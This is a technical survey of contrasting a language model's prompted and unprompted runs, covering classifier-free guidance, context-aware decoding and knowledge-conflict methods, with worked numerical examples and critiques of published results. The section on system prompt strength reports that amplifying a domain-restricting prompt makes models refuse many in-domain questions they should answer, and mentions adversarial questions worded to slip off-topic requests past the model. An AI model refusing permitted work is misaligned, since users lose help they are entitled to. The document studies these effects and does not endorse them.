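# Contrasting prompted and unprompted copies of one model as a training and steering signal

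## One model, two contexts, and the difference between them

A language model's output depends on everything in its input, so anyone who can read the model's probabilities can measure how one piece of that input affects them. They run the model twice on the same text, once with the piece in place and once without it, and compare the probabilities. The piece might be an instruction, a system prompt, a document, a few examples or the full solution to a maths problem. Researchers use the difference to steer a model while it generates text, to train new behaviour into it and to score existing text.

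### Next-token distributions

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.

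The network first computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. This score, the token's logit, can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If u(v) is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(u(v)) / Σ exp(u(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy case with four words: logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because it cancels in the division. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

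In a chat assistant, the software places a system prompt, such as "You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant", before the user's question, and the network continues the combined text. Removing the system prompt therefore only means deleting that part of the text.

The context, c, is the text under study. The rest of the input, usually a user's request, is x, and the response is y. The prompted copy of the model has c in its input and the unprompted copy does not. The two copies are separate runs of the same network with the same weights. In work on training, the prompted copy is the teacher and the unprompted copy is the student. The baseline context is whatever replaces c in the unprompted run. It is often empty, but it can also be a default system prompt, an opposite instruction or an irrelevant text, and each choice gives a different measurement.

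The usual number for how far apart two distributions lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)].

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because the average is over tokens from whichever distribution comes first. Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens, and reverse KL averages over the student's.

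### The log-ratio and its Bayes reading

For a single token yₜ in a response, the log-ratio is

log p(yₜ | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The log-ratio is positive when the context makes the token more probable and negative when it makes the token less probable. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so a log-ratio of 0.69 means that the token is twice as probable with the context as without it. Both runs score the same token after the same earlier tokens. The text being scored can come from the model itself, another model or a human.

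The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response:

log p(y|c,x) − log p(y|x) = Σₜ (log-ratio of yₜ).

If a response's three tokens have log-ratios of 0.69, 0 and 0.69, they sum to about 1.39, so the response is four times as probable with the context as without it.

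Bayes' rule gives this total a second meaning. The joint probability of the context and the response, given the request, factors in two ways:

p(c|x) · p(y|c,x) = p(y|x) · p(c|x,y).

Dividing both sides by p(c|x) · p(y|x) and taking logarithms leaves

log p(y|c,x) − log p(y|x) = log p(c|x,y) − log p(c|x).

We can compute the left side from just the two runs of the model. The right side is the amount by which the response raises the log-probability that the context was c. If a response has a high log-ratio, an observer could therefore guess the context from it. For example, a French answer to an English question is good evidence that somebody asked for French.

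Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. It compares the probability of two things occurring together with the probability expected if they were independent. Robert Fano introduced the measure in 1961, and *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied it to word association, where pairs such as "Hong" and "Kong" score very high. Here the pair is a response and a context. The measure is symmetric, so the same number measures how much the context raises the probability of the response and how much the response raises the probability of the context.

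The derivation assumes that the two runs are conditional distributions of a single joint distribution over contexts and responses, as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*. This means the unprompted probabilities must be a weighted average of the prompted ones over all possible contexts. The way a network computes its output does not guarantee this.

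Shen and colleagues tested a consequence of the assumption on multiple-choice questions in materials science, 100 for each of two models. They ran the model on each question once without a hint and four times with hints, each naming a different letter as the correct answer. They then checked whether some weighted average of the four hinted distributions over the letters reproduced the unhinted one. It did, to within 0.001, on all 100 questions for Qwen3-8B and on 80 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Most of the failures were on questions where OLMo ignored the hint. These results are weaker support for the assumption than they appear, because the test is easy to pass when each hint makes the model nearly certain of the letter it names, as it usually did for Qwen. Averages of the four hinted distributions can then reproduce almost any distribution over four letters. Shen and colleagues present the test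 only as a check at one position in the response, not as evidence about the full vocabulary or the tokens in the middle.

A more modest reading of the log-ratio doesn't need the assumption. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which copy writes a response, then hides the result. The odds that the prompted copy wrote it are the exponential of the log-ratio, whatever the two distributions are. The log-ratio is then evidence about which of two runs produced the text, and this reading doesn't require a prior probability over every context that might have existed.

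### A three-token example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The context swaps the probabilities of A and B and leaves C alone.

| Token | Unprompted | Prompted | Log-ratio | Distribution at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

If the context had a probability of 0.10 before the token appeared, then B raises it to 0.20, A lowers it to 0.05 and C leaves it at 0.10. The average of these three values, weighted by the unprompted probabilities, is 0.10, as it should be if the beliefs are consistent. In the coin-toss version, seeing B makes the odds two to one that the prompted copy produced it.

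The log-ratio averages +0.21 over the prompted copy's tokens, which is the forward KL, and −0.21 over the unprompted copy's tokens, which is minus the reverse KL. In general, the average is positive for text from the prompted copy and negative for text from the unprompted copy. The two averages are the same size here only because of the swap in this example.

The last column shows the effect of doubling the log-ratio. The guidance strength, γ, multiplies the log-ratio before it is added to the unprompted log-probabilities. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for language models. At γ = 0 the context has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary prompting. At γ = 2 each unprompted probability is multiplied by the square of its ratio, which gives 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15 for A, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for B and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for C. Dividing these by their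 sum, 1.45, gives the column.

B now has a probability of 0.83, well above any probability the model produces in either run. C has fallen from 0.10 to 0.07, even though the context has no bearing on it, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The KL divergence between the amplified and unprompted distributions has also grown, to 0.63 averaged over the amplified distribution's tokens and 0.79 averaged over the unprompted one's, so the direction of the divergence matters here.

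### Where the idea came from

Speech recognition researchers were already using mutual information as a training objective in 1986 and 1987. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, took it up to deal with a nuisance in early neural chatbots, which answered almost everything with "I don't know". Asked for a name, their baseline model ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert". Dull replies are fairly probable after any message, so a search for the most probable reply keeps finding them. Li and colleagues instead looked for the reply T to a message S that maximised

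log p(T|S) − λ log p(T),

where λ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are probable regardless of the message. At λ = 1 this is exactly the pointwise mutual information of message and reply. They also used Bayes' rule to rewrite the objective as a trade-off between p(T|S) and p(S|T), the probability of the message given the reply.

On Twitter conversations, the subtraction raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 4.86. The number of distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.107 to 0.175. The rewritten version, which reranked a list of candidate replies, scored higher on both measures, at 5.22 and 0.270. The test set somewhat favoured the method because the reference replies were chosen partly for how interesting they were.

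Subtracting log p(T) also produced ungrammatical replies, because the term is high for fluent sentences as well as dull ones. Pointwise mutual information is known to favour rare events. A token whose probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a log-ratio of 2.3, far above B's 0.69 in the example, but is still a poor choice in most sentences. The bad grammar tended to come late in a reply, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words.

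The same subtraction can also be used to choose among fixed answers. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) scores each candidate answer by its probability after the full question divided by its probability after a short generic string, usually the end of the question. For a premise such as "The bar closed because", the short string would be roughly "because". An empty baseline would have penalised answers for being clauses. The short string keeps the expected kind of answer the same and removes only the question's details.

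Image-generation researchers arrived at the idea separately. An existing method steered an image model with a second network, a classifier that recognised the desired class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for the classifier. They trained one model while randomly withholding the class label, so that the model could run with or without the label, and amplified the difference between the two outputs. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of an image's probability with the label to its probability without it acts as an implicit classifier. Ho and Salimans warned that a classifier obtained by inverting an imperfect generative model comes with no guarantees. This is much the same concern as the one about the joint distribution above, but the method still worked well for images.

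Language models need no such special training. As Sanchez and colleagues point out, they learn from finite windows of text, so a text without its opening is an ordinary input. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) applied the contrast to documents, identified the ratio as pointwise mutual information, and related its method to others that subtract one model's predictions from another's. Contrastive decoding, from 2022, subtracts the predictions of a small, weak model from those of a large one, and an earlier method subtracts the predictions of a model exposed to toxic language. The result of subtracting across two networks reflects every way in which they differ, whereas running one network twice keeps the weights identical and changes only the input.

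### What the difference is for, and what might be in it

Amplifying the log-ratio during generation can make the model follow an instruction or a document more closely. In training, the student can learn to match the teacher, typically by minimising a KL divergence between them, until the behaviour persists without the context. The log-ratio can also serve as a reward for each token or as a score for a whole response. Running a model under different prompts can produce pairs of responses in which the preferred one is already labelled.

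Each of these uses treats the difference as the effect of the context's content. Some of the log-ratios that researchers have examined give reason to doubt this. In a coding example from Shen and colleagues, where the context was feedback on the problem, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm. In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the prompted copy a verified solution to a competition maths problem. The solution raised the probability of words like "Given" and "holds" and lowered that of "Wait" and "Maybe", which a model uses when it starts to reconsider. *Purified OPSD* (2026) splits the training signal into a part induced by the reference solution and a remainder tied to the question, and finds that the first part dominates.

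The formula cannot show how much of the difference between the two distributions is due to the content of the context and how much to the presence of any context at all, because c enters it as a single string. Besides adding content, the context makes the prompted copy's input longer, gives it a certain format and suggests a certain kind of situation, such as one in which the answer is already known.

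## Amplifying a prompt at generation time: classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance applies the calculation from the three-token example to every token while the model is writing. The software runs both copies, combines their next-token distributions and samples a token from the result:

log p_γ(yₜ) = log p_u(yₜ) + γ [log p_c(yₜ) − log p_u(yₜ)] + constant.

Here p_c is the prompted distribution, p_u is the unprompted one, and the constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The software then appends the sampled token to both inputs, so the two copies always continue the same text. The weights don't change, and a user can choose a different γ for every request.

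### From images to text

The method comes from diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image. Ho and Salimans computed this estimate twice, with the class label and without it, and combined the two as

(1 + w) × (estimate with label) − w × (estimate without label).

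If γ = 1 + w, this is the formula above with noise estimates instead of log-probabilities. The second estimate comes from giving the network the null label that replaced withheld labels during training.

For language models, Sanchez and colleagues produced the unprompted run by deleting the prompt. On short-answer benchmarks they kept the prompt's last token, which gave the unprompted run something to continue. They used logits, which give the same result as log-probabilities.

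At γ = 1.5, guidance raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 73.6% to 81.3%. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also did worse on TriviaQA. One plausible reason is that giving the passage more weight helps on LAMBADA, where the missing word depends on the passage, whereas the answer to a trivia question has to come from what the model learned in training.

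Stronger guidance hurt performance on harder tasks. Without guidance, CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, solved 11.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. It solved 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell even at γ = 1.1, from 22.0% to 20.1%. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which makes repeated attempts more alike, so the model may never solve some problems that it solved occasionally without guidance.

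Guidance also needs two forward passes for every token, one per copy, which roughly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues compared it with ordinary prompting of a model twice the size, which uses about the same computation. They found no statistically significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each option did better on two of the other four. This suggests that the second pass isn't wasted, though it doesn't show that the two options are equally good.

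*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the method as not widely adopted in language models, but it is standard in models that generate images token by token. Zhou, Pan and colleagues investigated why these image models depend on it in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026). When they always took the prompted copy's most probable token, the images were nearly uniform blocks of colour. Both copies put the most weight on repeating earlier tokens, and the difference between them contained most of the texture. When they took tokens from the difference alone, the images had far too much texture. Guidance therefore improves these images largely by correcting a bias that the two copies share, rather than by making the images follow the prompt more closely.

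### Negative prompts

Sanchez and colleagues also used a negative prompt, c̄, as the baseline context. It describes what the output should move away from:

log p_γ(yₜ) = log p(yₜ|c̄, x, …) + γ [log p(yₜ|c, x, …) − log p(yₜ|c̄, x, …)] + constant,

where the dots stand for the earlier tokens of the response. The user's request x appears in both runs. At γ = 1 the negative prompt cancels out and has no effect. At γ = 2 the formula counts the log-probability under c twice and subtracts the log-probability under c̄ once.

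They tried this on GPT4All, an early open chatbot whose replies often failed to reflect changes to its system prompt. The default system prompt, which ended with an instruction to "write an appropriate response", served as the negative prompt. The edited version replaced "an appropriate response" with something else, such as "a sad response". Since the two prompts were otherwise identical, the difference between the runs mostly reflected the requested mood.

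In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on pairs of replies, one with guidance and one without, at guidance strengths (γ) from 1 to 6. At γ = 3, they judged that the guided reply followed the system prompt better in 75% of cases. They judged it more relevant to the user's question in 52% of cases, so guidance had not reduced relevance at that strength, but relevance did fall at γ = 4 and above. Each percentage is based on only about a hundred votes, because the votes were spread over six strengths.

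### Improbable tokens

The formula can promote a token that neither copy would be likely to write. Add a fourth token, D, to the three-token example, with a probability of 0.1% in the prompted run and 0.0001% in the unprompted run. At γ = 2 its raw weight, before the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1, is

0.001² / 0.000001 = 1.

B, the token that the context favours, has a raw weight of 1.2. After the division, B has a probability of 49% and D has 41%. The problem grows sharply with guidance strength. D's probability is about 3% at γ = 1.5 and more than 99% at γ = 3.

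Odd tokens sometimes have high log-ratios. Sanchez and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by log-ratio at each step of the continuation for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". Many of the top tokens made sense, such as "dragons" and "Cathedral", but after the word "flew", the top five included "swoop" and fragments such as "ukong" and "skelet".

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, addressed this by adding a plausibility threshold, borrowed from contrastive decoding. The sampler discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most probable token's, and they use 0.1. They reason that the model shouldn't produce a token that is very improbable under the normal prompt, however much the prompt raises its probability. (Their printed formula leaves the prompt out of this probability, but a threshold on the unprompted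 probability would discard tokens that only the prompt makes likely.) In the example, the cutoff is a tenth of 0.6, or 0.06, so the sampler discards D and keeps C, which has a probability of 0.10. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer has a clean probabilistic interpretation.

Guidance with the threshold was tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using several benchmarks that measure how well a model follows system prompts. On one that includes worked examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, as distractions, the pass rate rose from 63.3% to 78.8% at the best guidance strength. On formatting and length constraints placed in the system prompt, it rose from 66.6% to 77.2%. On a benchmark of rules that users try to get the model to break, it rose only from 62.3% to 64.0%. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because each is the best result from ten strengths tried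 on the test itself.

Mu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on examples of good system-prompt behaviour and then on preference pairs, which helped more than guidance did. Without guidance, the fine-tuned model scored 81.3%, 84.0% and 85.3% on the same three tests, and guidance added less than three points to any of them. They suggest that guidance amplifies a mechanism for obeying system prompts that the model already has. This fits the small gains after training, since there was less left to correct. The threshold brought only modest gains at the strengths they tried, so tokens like D may be less of a problem in practice than expected from the arithmetic, at least for γ up to 2.

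### One token at a time or the whole response

Because the log-ratios of the tokens add up to that of the response, it might seem that multiplying each of them by γ gives the same distribution as reweighting whole responses, with

P(y) proportional to p_c(y)^γ / p_u(y)^(γ−1).

The two distributions differ because guidance divides by a new total at every token. In a two-token example, the first token is M or N, and both copies give each a probability of 0.5. After M, both copies give X and Y a probability of 0.5 each. After N, the unprompted copy still gives 0.5 to each, but the prompted copy gives 0.9 to X and 0.1 to Y.

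| Response | Unprompted | Prompted | Token by token, γ = 2 | Whole response, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, X | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| M, Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| N, X | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| N, Y | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The prompted and unprompted copies give the same probabilities for the first token, so token-by-token guidance doesn't change them, and half of the responses still begin with N. Reweighting whole responses raises that share to 62%, because N leads to the response that the prompt favours most.

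The gap arises because guidance divides the raw weights for the second token by their total to get probabilities. That total is 1 after M, but 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 after N. For any γ above 1, the total is 1 where the two copies agree and grows as their predictions diverge. Guidance therefore gives openings that lead to strongly prompt-dependent tokens less weight than whole-response reweighting does.

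Sanchez and colleagues treat the two distributions as proportional, which would be valid only if the totals were the same for every response. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) raises a related difficulty, that the reweighted product is not a normalised distribution, so it is unclear how to sample tokens from it. *Cola2* (2026), which uses guidance to generate text, states that reweighting tokens gives no guarantee about the complete output.

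Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) derived the missing factor in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*. Sampling from the whole-response distribution one token at a time requires multiplying each token's raw weight by what they call a future correction. This is the factor by which the reweighting will change a continuation, averaged over all the continuations the unprompted copy might write. In the example, it is 1 for M and 1.64 for N. It equals 1 at the last token because nothing follows. At any earlier token, calculating it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for text of ordinary length.

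A similar gap exists with only one distribution. Lowering a model's sampling temperature raises each next-token probability to a power and then renormalises. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proved that this differs from raising the probability of whole responses to the same power, and they say the two are commonly mistaken for equivalents. Sharpening whole responses favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations over tokens that lead to many less probable ones. To sample from this distribution approximately, Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite a response from a random point onwards and accept or reject the new version according to its probability. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead generates tokens as usual and attaches a weight at each step to correct for renormalising token by token.

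It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. Tan and colleagues compared low-temperature sampling with an approximate whole-response sampler on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8% with low temperature and 62.6% with the whole-response sampler, but DeepSeek-Math-7B scored about 43% with both.

There is less evidence for contrasting two prompts. Tan and colleagues contrasted a context introducing a response "with excellent reasoning" with one introducing "wrong reasoning". Their method extends a set of drafts by a chunk of tokens at a time, scores each draft by its ordinary log-probability plus a multiple of the contrast, and drops the lowest-scoring ones. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, it solved up to 48.0% of MATH500, against 39.8% for the same kind of search without the contrast. But they did not test ordinary token-by-token guidance with the same two contexts,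 so the gain can't be credited to the better approximation.

A separate run tested whether the wording mattered. Two neutral contexts, which assigned the response to "control group one" or "control group two", scored 38.0%, no better than no context. The contrast between excellent and wrong reasoning scored 50.9%. Extra prompt text alone did not produce the gain on this model and benchmark.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports a more direct test of a method that combines a model's predictions after several lines of reasoning. On a coding benchmark, sampling with a whole-response correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers and left task performance about the same. The test used one model and a different formula, but the result is a reason not to assume that the exact distribution would give noticeably better text.

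### System prompt strength

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested guidance on system prompts more broadly in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. Their baseline was a default system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". They call the extra weight on the difference "system prompt strength", or α, so α = γ − 1. They tested three Qwen-2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B on five benchmarks.

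One of these, IFEval, checks whether a response meets constraints that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Under strict scoring, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.8% to 80.3% at γ = 2, then fell to 76.7% at γ = 3. The other four models gained 1.1 to 2.5 points at γ = 2 but scored below their starting points at γ = 3. The average gain at γ = 2, calculated from the scores in Dong and colleagues' table, is about 3 points, more than half of it from Llama, though they state an average of 5.2. The table also does not fit their claim that models with lower starting scores benefited most, since the lowest starter, Qwen-2.5-7B, gained 1.2 points and Llama started second highest.

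Guidance made Qwen-2.5-7B less sensitive to phrasing. Across five wordings of the same constraints, its strict score ranged from about 57% to 64% with ordinary prompting and from 65% to 69% with guidance at γ = 2. The main results used the wording that gained least, so they may understate the gain for this model.

Guidance makes more difference when the system prompt conflicts with the model's training as an assistant. Told to answer maths problems like a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% right with ordinary prompting, but 31.5% at γ = 2 and 11% at γ = 3. When the same model was told to answer like a strong student, its accuracy went from 92.5% to 90% and then 75.5%, which gives an idea of how much guidance damaged its performance in general. So nearly all of the weak student's drop at γ = 2 was the requested behaviour, while at γ = 3 the model was also making mistakes the prompt hadn't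 asked for.

OffTopicEval shows a more serious side effect. Its system prompts restrict the model to one field, such as medicine, so the model should answer questions in that field and refuse all others. In Dong and colleagues' table, acceptance of in-domain questions falls with strength for all five models, although their text says it "remains stable or even increases". For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 98.9% to 72.5% and then to 43.9%, so at γ = 3 the model refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer.

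The benchmark's summary score partly hides this. It is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for in-domain questions and the refusal rate for other questions, so it stays low if either is low. Llama initially refused very little, so its score rose from 17.6 to 49.9 at γ = 2 even as it became less useful within its field. Qwen-2.5-7B initially accepted only 53% of in-domain questions, and its score fell at both strengths.

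Later in the paper Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast with the default prompt often works by refusing too much. They therefore also tried an explicit negative prompt, which describes an "overly helpful assistant" that answers everything regardless of its role. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Measure | Baseline context | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
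| In-domain questions accepted | Default | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| In-domain questions accepted | Overly helpful | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Other questions refused | Default | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| Other questions refused | Overly helpful | 17.9 | 44.1 | 55.3 |
| Adversarial other questions refused | Default | 1.4 | 15.4 | 30.4 |
| Adversarial other questions refused | Overly helpful | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

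With the negative prompt, Llama kept answering questions in its field and refused many more of the others. But for all five models, the negative prompt produced fewer refusals of adversarial questions, which are worded to get an off-topic request past the model, than the default baseline did at the same γ. Dong and colleagues nevertheless present these questions as a particular strength of the negative prompt.

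Both versions used the same target system prompt but different baselines, so guidance amplified different behaviour. In the contrast with the default prompt, the log-ratio evidently included a general push towards refusal as well as the distinction between permitted and forbidden topics, so multiplying the log-ratio strengthened both.

### The same subtraction inside the network

Researchers also subtract a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They run the model under contrasting prompts, average one layer's activations for each side, and take the difference as a steering vector, which they add to that layer's activations while the model writes. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built vectors this way for traits such as sycophancy, using system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. Because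 the vector is fixed in advance, steering needs no second run during generation, whereas guidance recomputes the log-ratio at every token. Steering does need access to the network's inner layers, and Dong and colleagues also cite evidence that the vectors generalise poorly and a lack of standard tools. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting steered Gemma models better than all the activation-based methods they tested, including one that subtracts average activations.

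## Making a model rely on a supplied document: context-aware decoding

Developers often put a document in a model's input so that its answers draw on newer or more reliable information than its training data. A knowledge conflict arises when the document supports a different answer from the one the model gives without it. In 2023, Shi and colleagues reported that LLaMA answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, even though its input included a document listing the victories of 1978, 1986 and 2022.

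Their remedy, context-aware decoding, is classifier-free guidance with the document as the context. The question stays in both copies, so the log-ratio measures what the document adds to the question. The next token comes from

softmax[(1 + α) logit(y | c, x, …) − α logit(y | x, …)],

which is the guidance formula with γ = 1 + α.

Suppose the unprompted copy gives "Two" a probability of 0.80 and "Three" 0.10, and the document changes these to 0.50 and 0.40. Other tokens share the remaining 0.10 in both runs. The document has quadrupled the probability of "Three", but "Two" is still more likely. At γ = 2, the raw weights are 0.5²/0.8 = 0.31 for "Two", 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "Three" and 0.1 for the rest, so "Three" gets 80% of the probability. "Three" becomes more likely than "Two" when γ exceeds about 1.12.

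### The first results

To test cases where the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, Shi and colleagues used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which the correct answer has been replaced with a random one. A model scores by giving the replacement, so the test measures how closely it follows the document, not whether its answers are true. At γ = 2, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On MemoTrap, which asks the model to end well-known proverbs with an unusual word, its score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. Among OPT models, larger ones gained more on both tests.

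They also reported better news summaries at γ = 1.5. LLaMA-30B's factual consistency score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of articles. A reproducibility study, *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), also found fewer factual errors in models with up to 11 billion parameters.

The original summary tests compared context-aware decoding with random sampling, which sometimes picks poor tokens. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) instead used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, for every method. With Llama3-70B, context-aware decoding then scored slightly below ordinary prompting for factual consistency on both sets of news articles (91.0 against 91.4, and 84.3 against 85.3), but it raised the score from 76.7 to 83.9 on summaries of a single topic in a long dialogue. Some of the original gain on news may therefore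 have come from making random sampling more cautious, though the models and the consistency measures also differed.

### When the document and the model agree

A document that only confirms the model's answer still changes many probabilities. The correct answer may already be so probable that its probability can't increase much, while another answer associated with the document's text can become many times more probable.

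For example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.88 in both copies, and a rival answer rises from 0.01 without the document to 0.11 with it. With ordinary prompting, the rival is far behind. At γ = 2, its raw weight is 0.11²/0.01 = 1.21, against 0.88 for the correct answer, so the rival becomes the most likely output. The plausibility threshold from the previous section wouldn't prevent this, because 0.11 is more than a tenth of 0.88.

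*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives a real example of this kind of error. When asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model correctly answered "Michael Gambon", both without a document and with one that confirmed that answer. Context-aware decoding and two of its adaptive successors changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect by putting Llama3-70B's own answers into the passages, so that the passages matched them. The table shows percent accuracy on these questions and on a sample from NQ-Swap.

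| Method | Conflict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| Context-aware decoding, γ = 2 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

By these figures, context-aware decoding beats ordinary prompting only if the document contradicts the model on more than about 46% of the questions. It also reordered the 20 most probable tokens about as much without a conflict as with one. The rank correlation with the ordinary prompted distribution was 0.57 without conflict and 0.56 with it. The amount of reordering is therefore a poor indicator of whether the document contradicts the model.

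### Varying the strength

AdaCAD, Wang and colleagues' method, sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two copies' distributions. This divergence is the average of two KL divergences, each measured from one copy's distribution to the mean of both. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

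In the World Cup example the divergence is 0.09, so γ = 1.09. This is slightly below the 1.12 needed to change the answer, so the model still answers "Two". The table above shows the same trade-off, with AdaCAD doing little harm when the document and the model agree but correcting far fewer conflicts than a fixed γ of 2.

Across four models and six question-answering datasets, AdaCAD scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary prompting on average. About 90% of that gain came from NQ-Swap, where every document conflicts with the original answer. On the other five datasets, Llama3-8B averaged 62.6% with AdaCAD and 62.9% with ordinary prompting.

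COIECD, from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tries to identify the individual tokens involved in a conflict. It relies on the idea that in natural text, a token's surprisal (minus its log-probability) stays close to the entropy, which is the average surprisal. The method takes each token's surprisal in the prompted copy, subtracts the unprompted copy's entropy and applies a softmax. Tokens near either extreme count as conflicting. The scores are then

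- log p_u + α × log-ratio for non-conflicting tokens
- log p_c + α × log-ratio for conflicting tokens.

At α = 1, the value in the experiments, this means γ = 1 for non-conflicting tokens and γ = 2 for conflicting ones.

The printed rule has a flaw, however. The entropy is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, and the sorting depends only on the prompted copy. At the paper's settings, if two or more tokens have over a quarter of the top token's probability, those tokens count as conflicting. The rule therefore mostly detects uncertainty in the prompted copy, which need not mean that the copies disagree.

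COIECD's results are mixed. On ordinary Natural Questions, FLAN-T5-3B scored 46.0% with ordinary prompting, 38.9% with context-aware decoding and 48.8% with COIECD. But in Wang and colleagues' conflict test, COIECD scored 50.8%, slightly below ordinary prompting. The two methods had almost the same effects in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, where Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) split questions by whether Llama2-7B agreed with the document. When it agreed, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 79.5% with context-aware decoding and 81.1% with COIECD. On the other questions, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.9% and 57.5%, respectively.

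Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals:

- The Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL divergence, set here to be sensitive to improbable tokens.
- The entropy gap, which is how much the document reduces the model's uncertainty.
- Peakedness, the gap between the prompted copy's two most probable tokens.

From these they compute a weight λ between 0 and 1 for mixing the two copies. λ plays the role of γ, and because it is at most 1, the printed formula never goes beyond ordinary prompting. The formula also lowers λ as conflict rises, although the accompanying text describes the opposite.

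Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama3-70B's score on NQ-Swap from 55.7% to 88.3%. That gain is hard to explain with a formula that can only move the model back towards its unprompted answer. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in the public code, which fixes λ at 0.5 and adds the log-ratio once more, making γ = 1.5 at every token.

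The reported gains also did not appear in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Khandelwal and colleagues report that Llama3-8B's score on TriviaQA rose from 85.7% to 90.4%, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that it fell from 54.4% to 39.0%. The starting scores are so far apart that the prompts or the scoring must have differed considerably.

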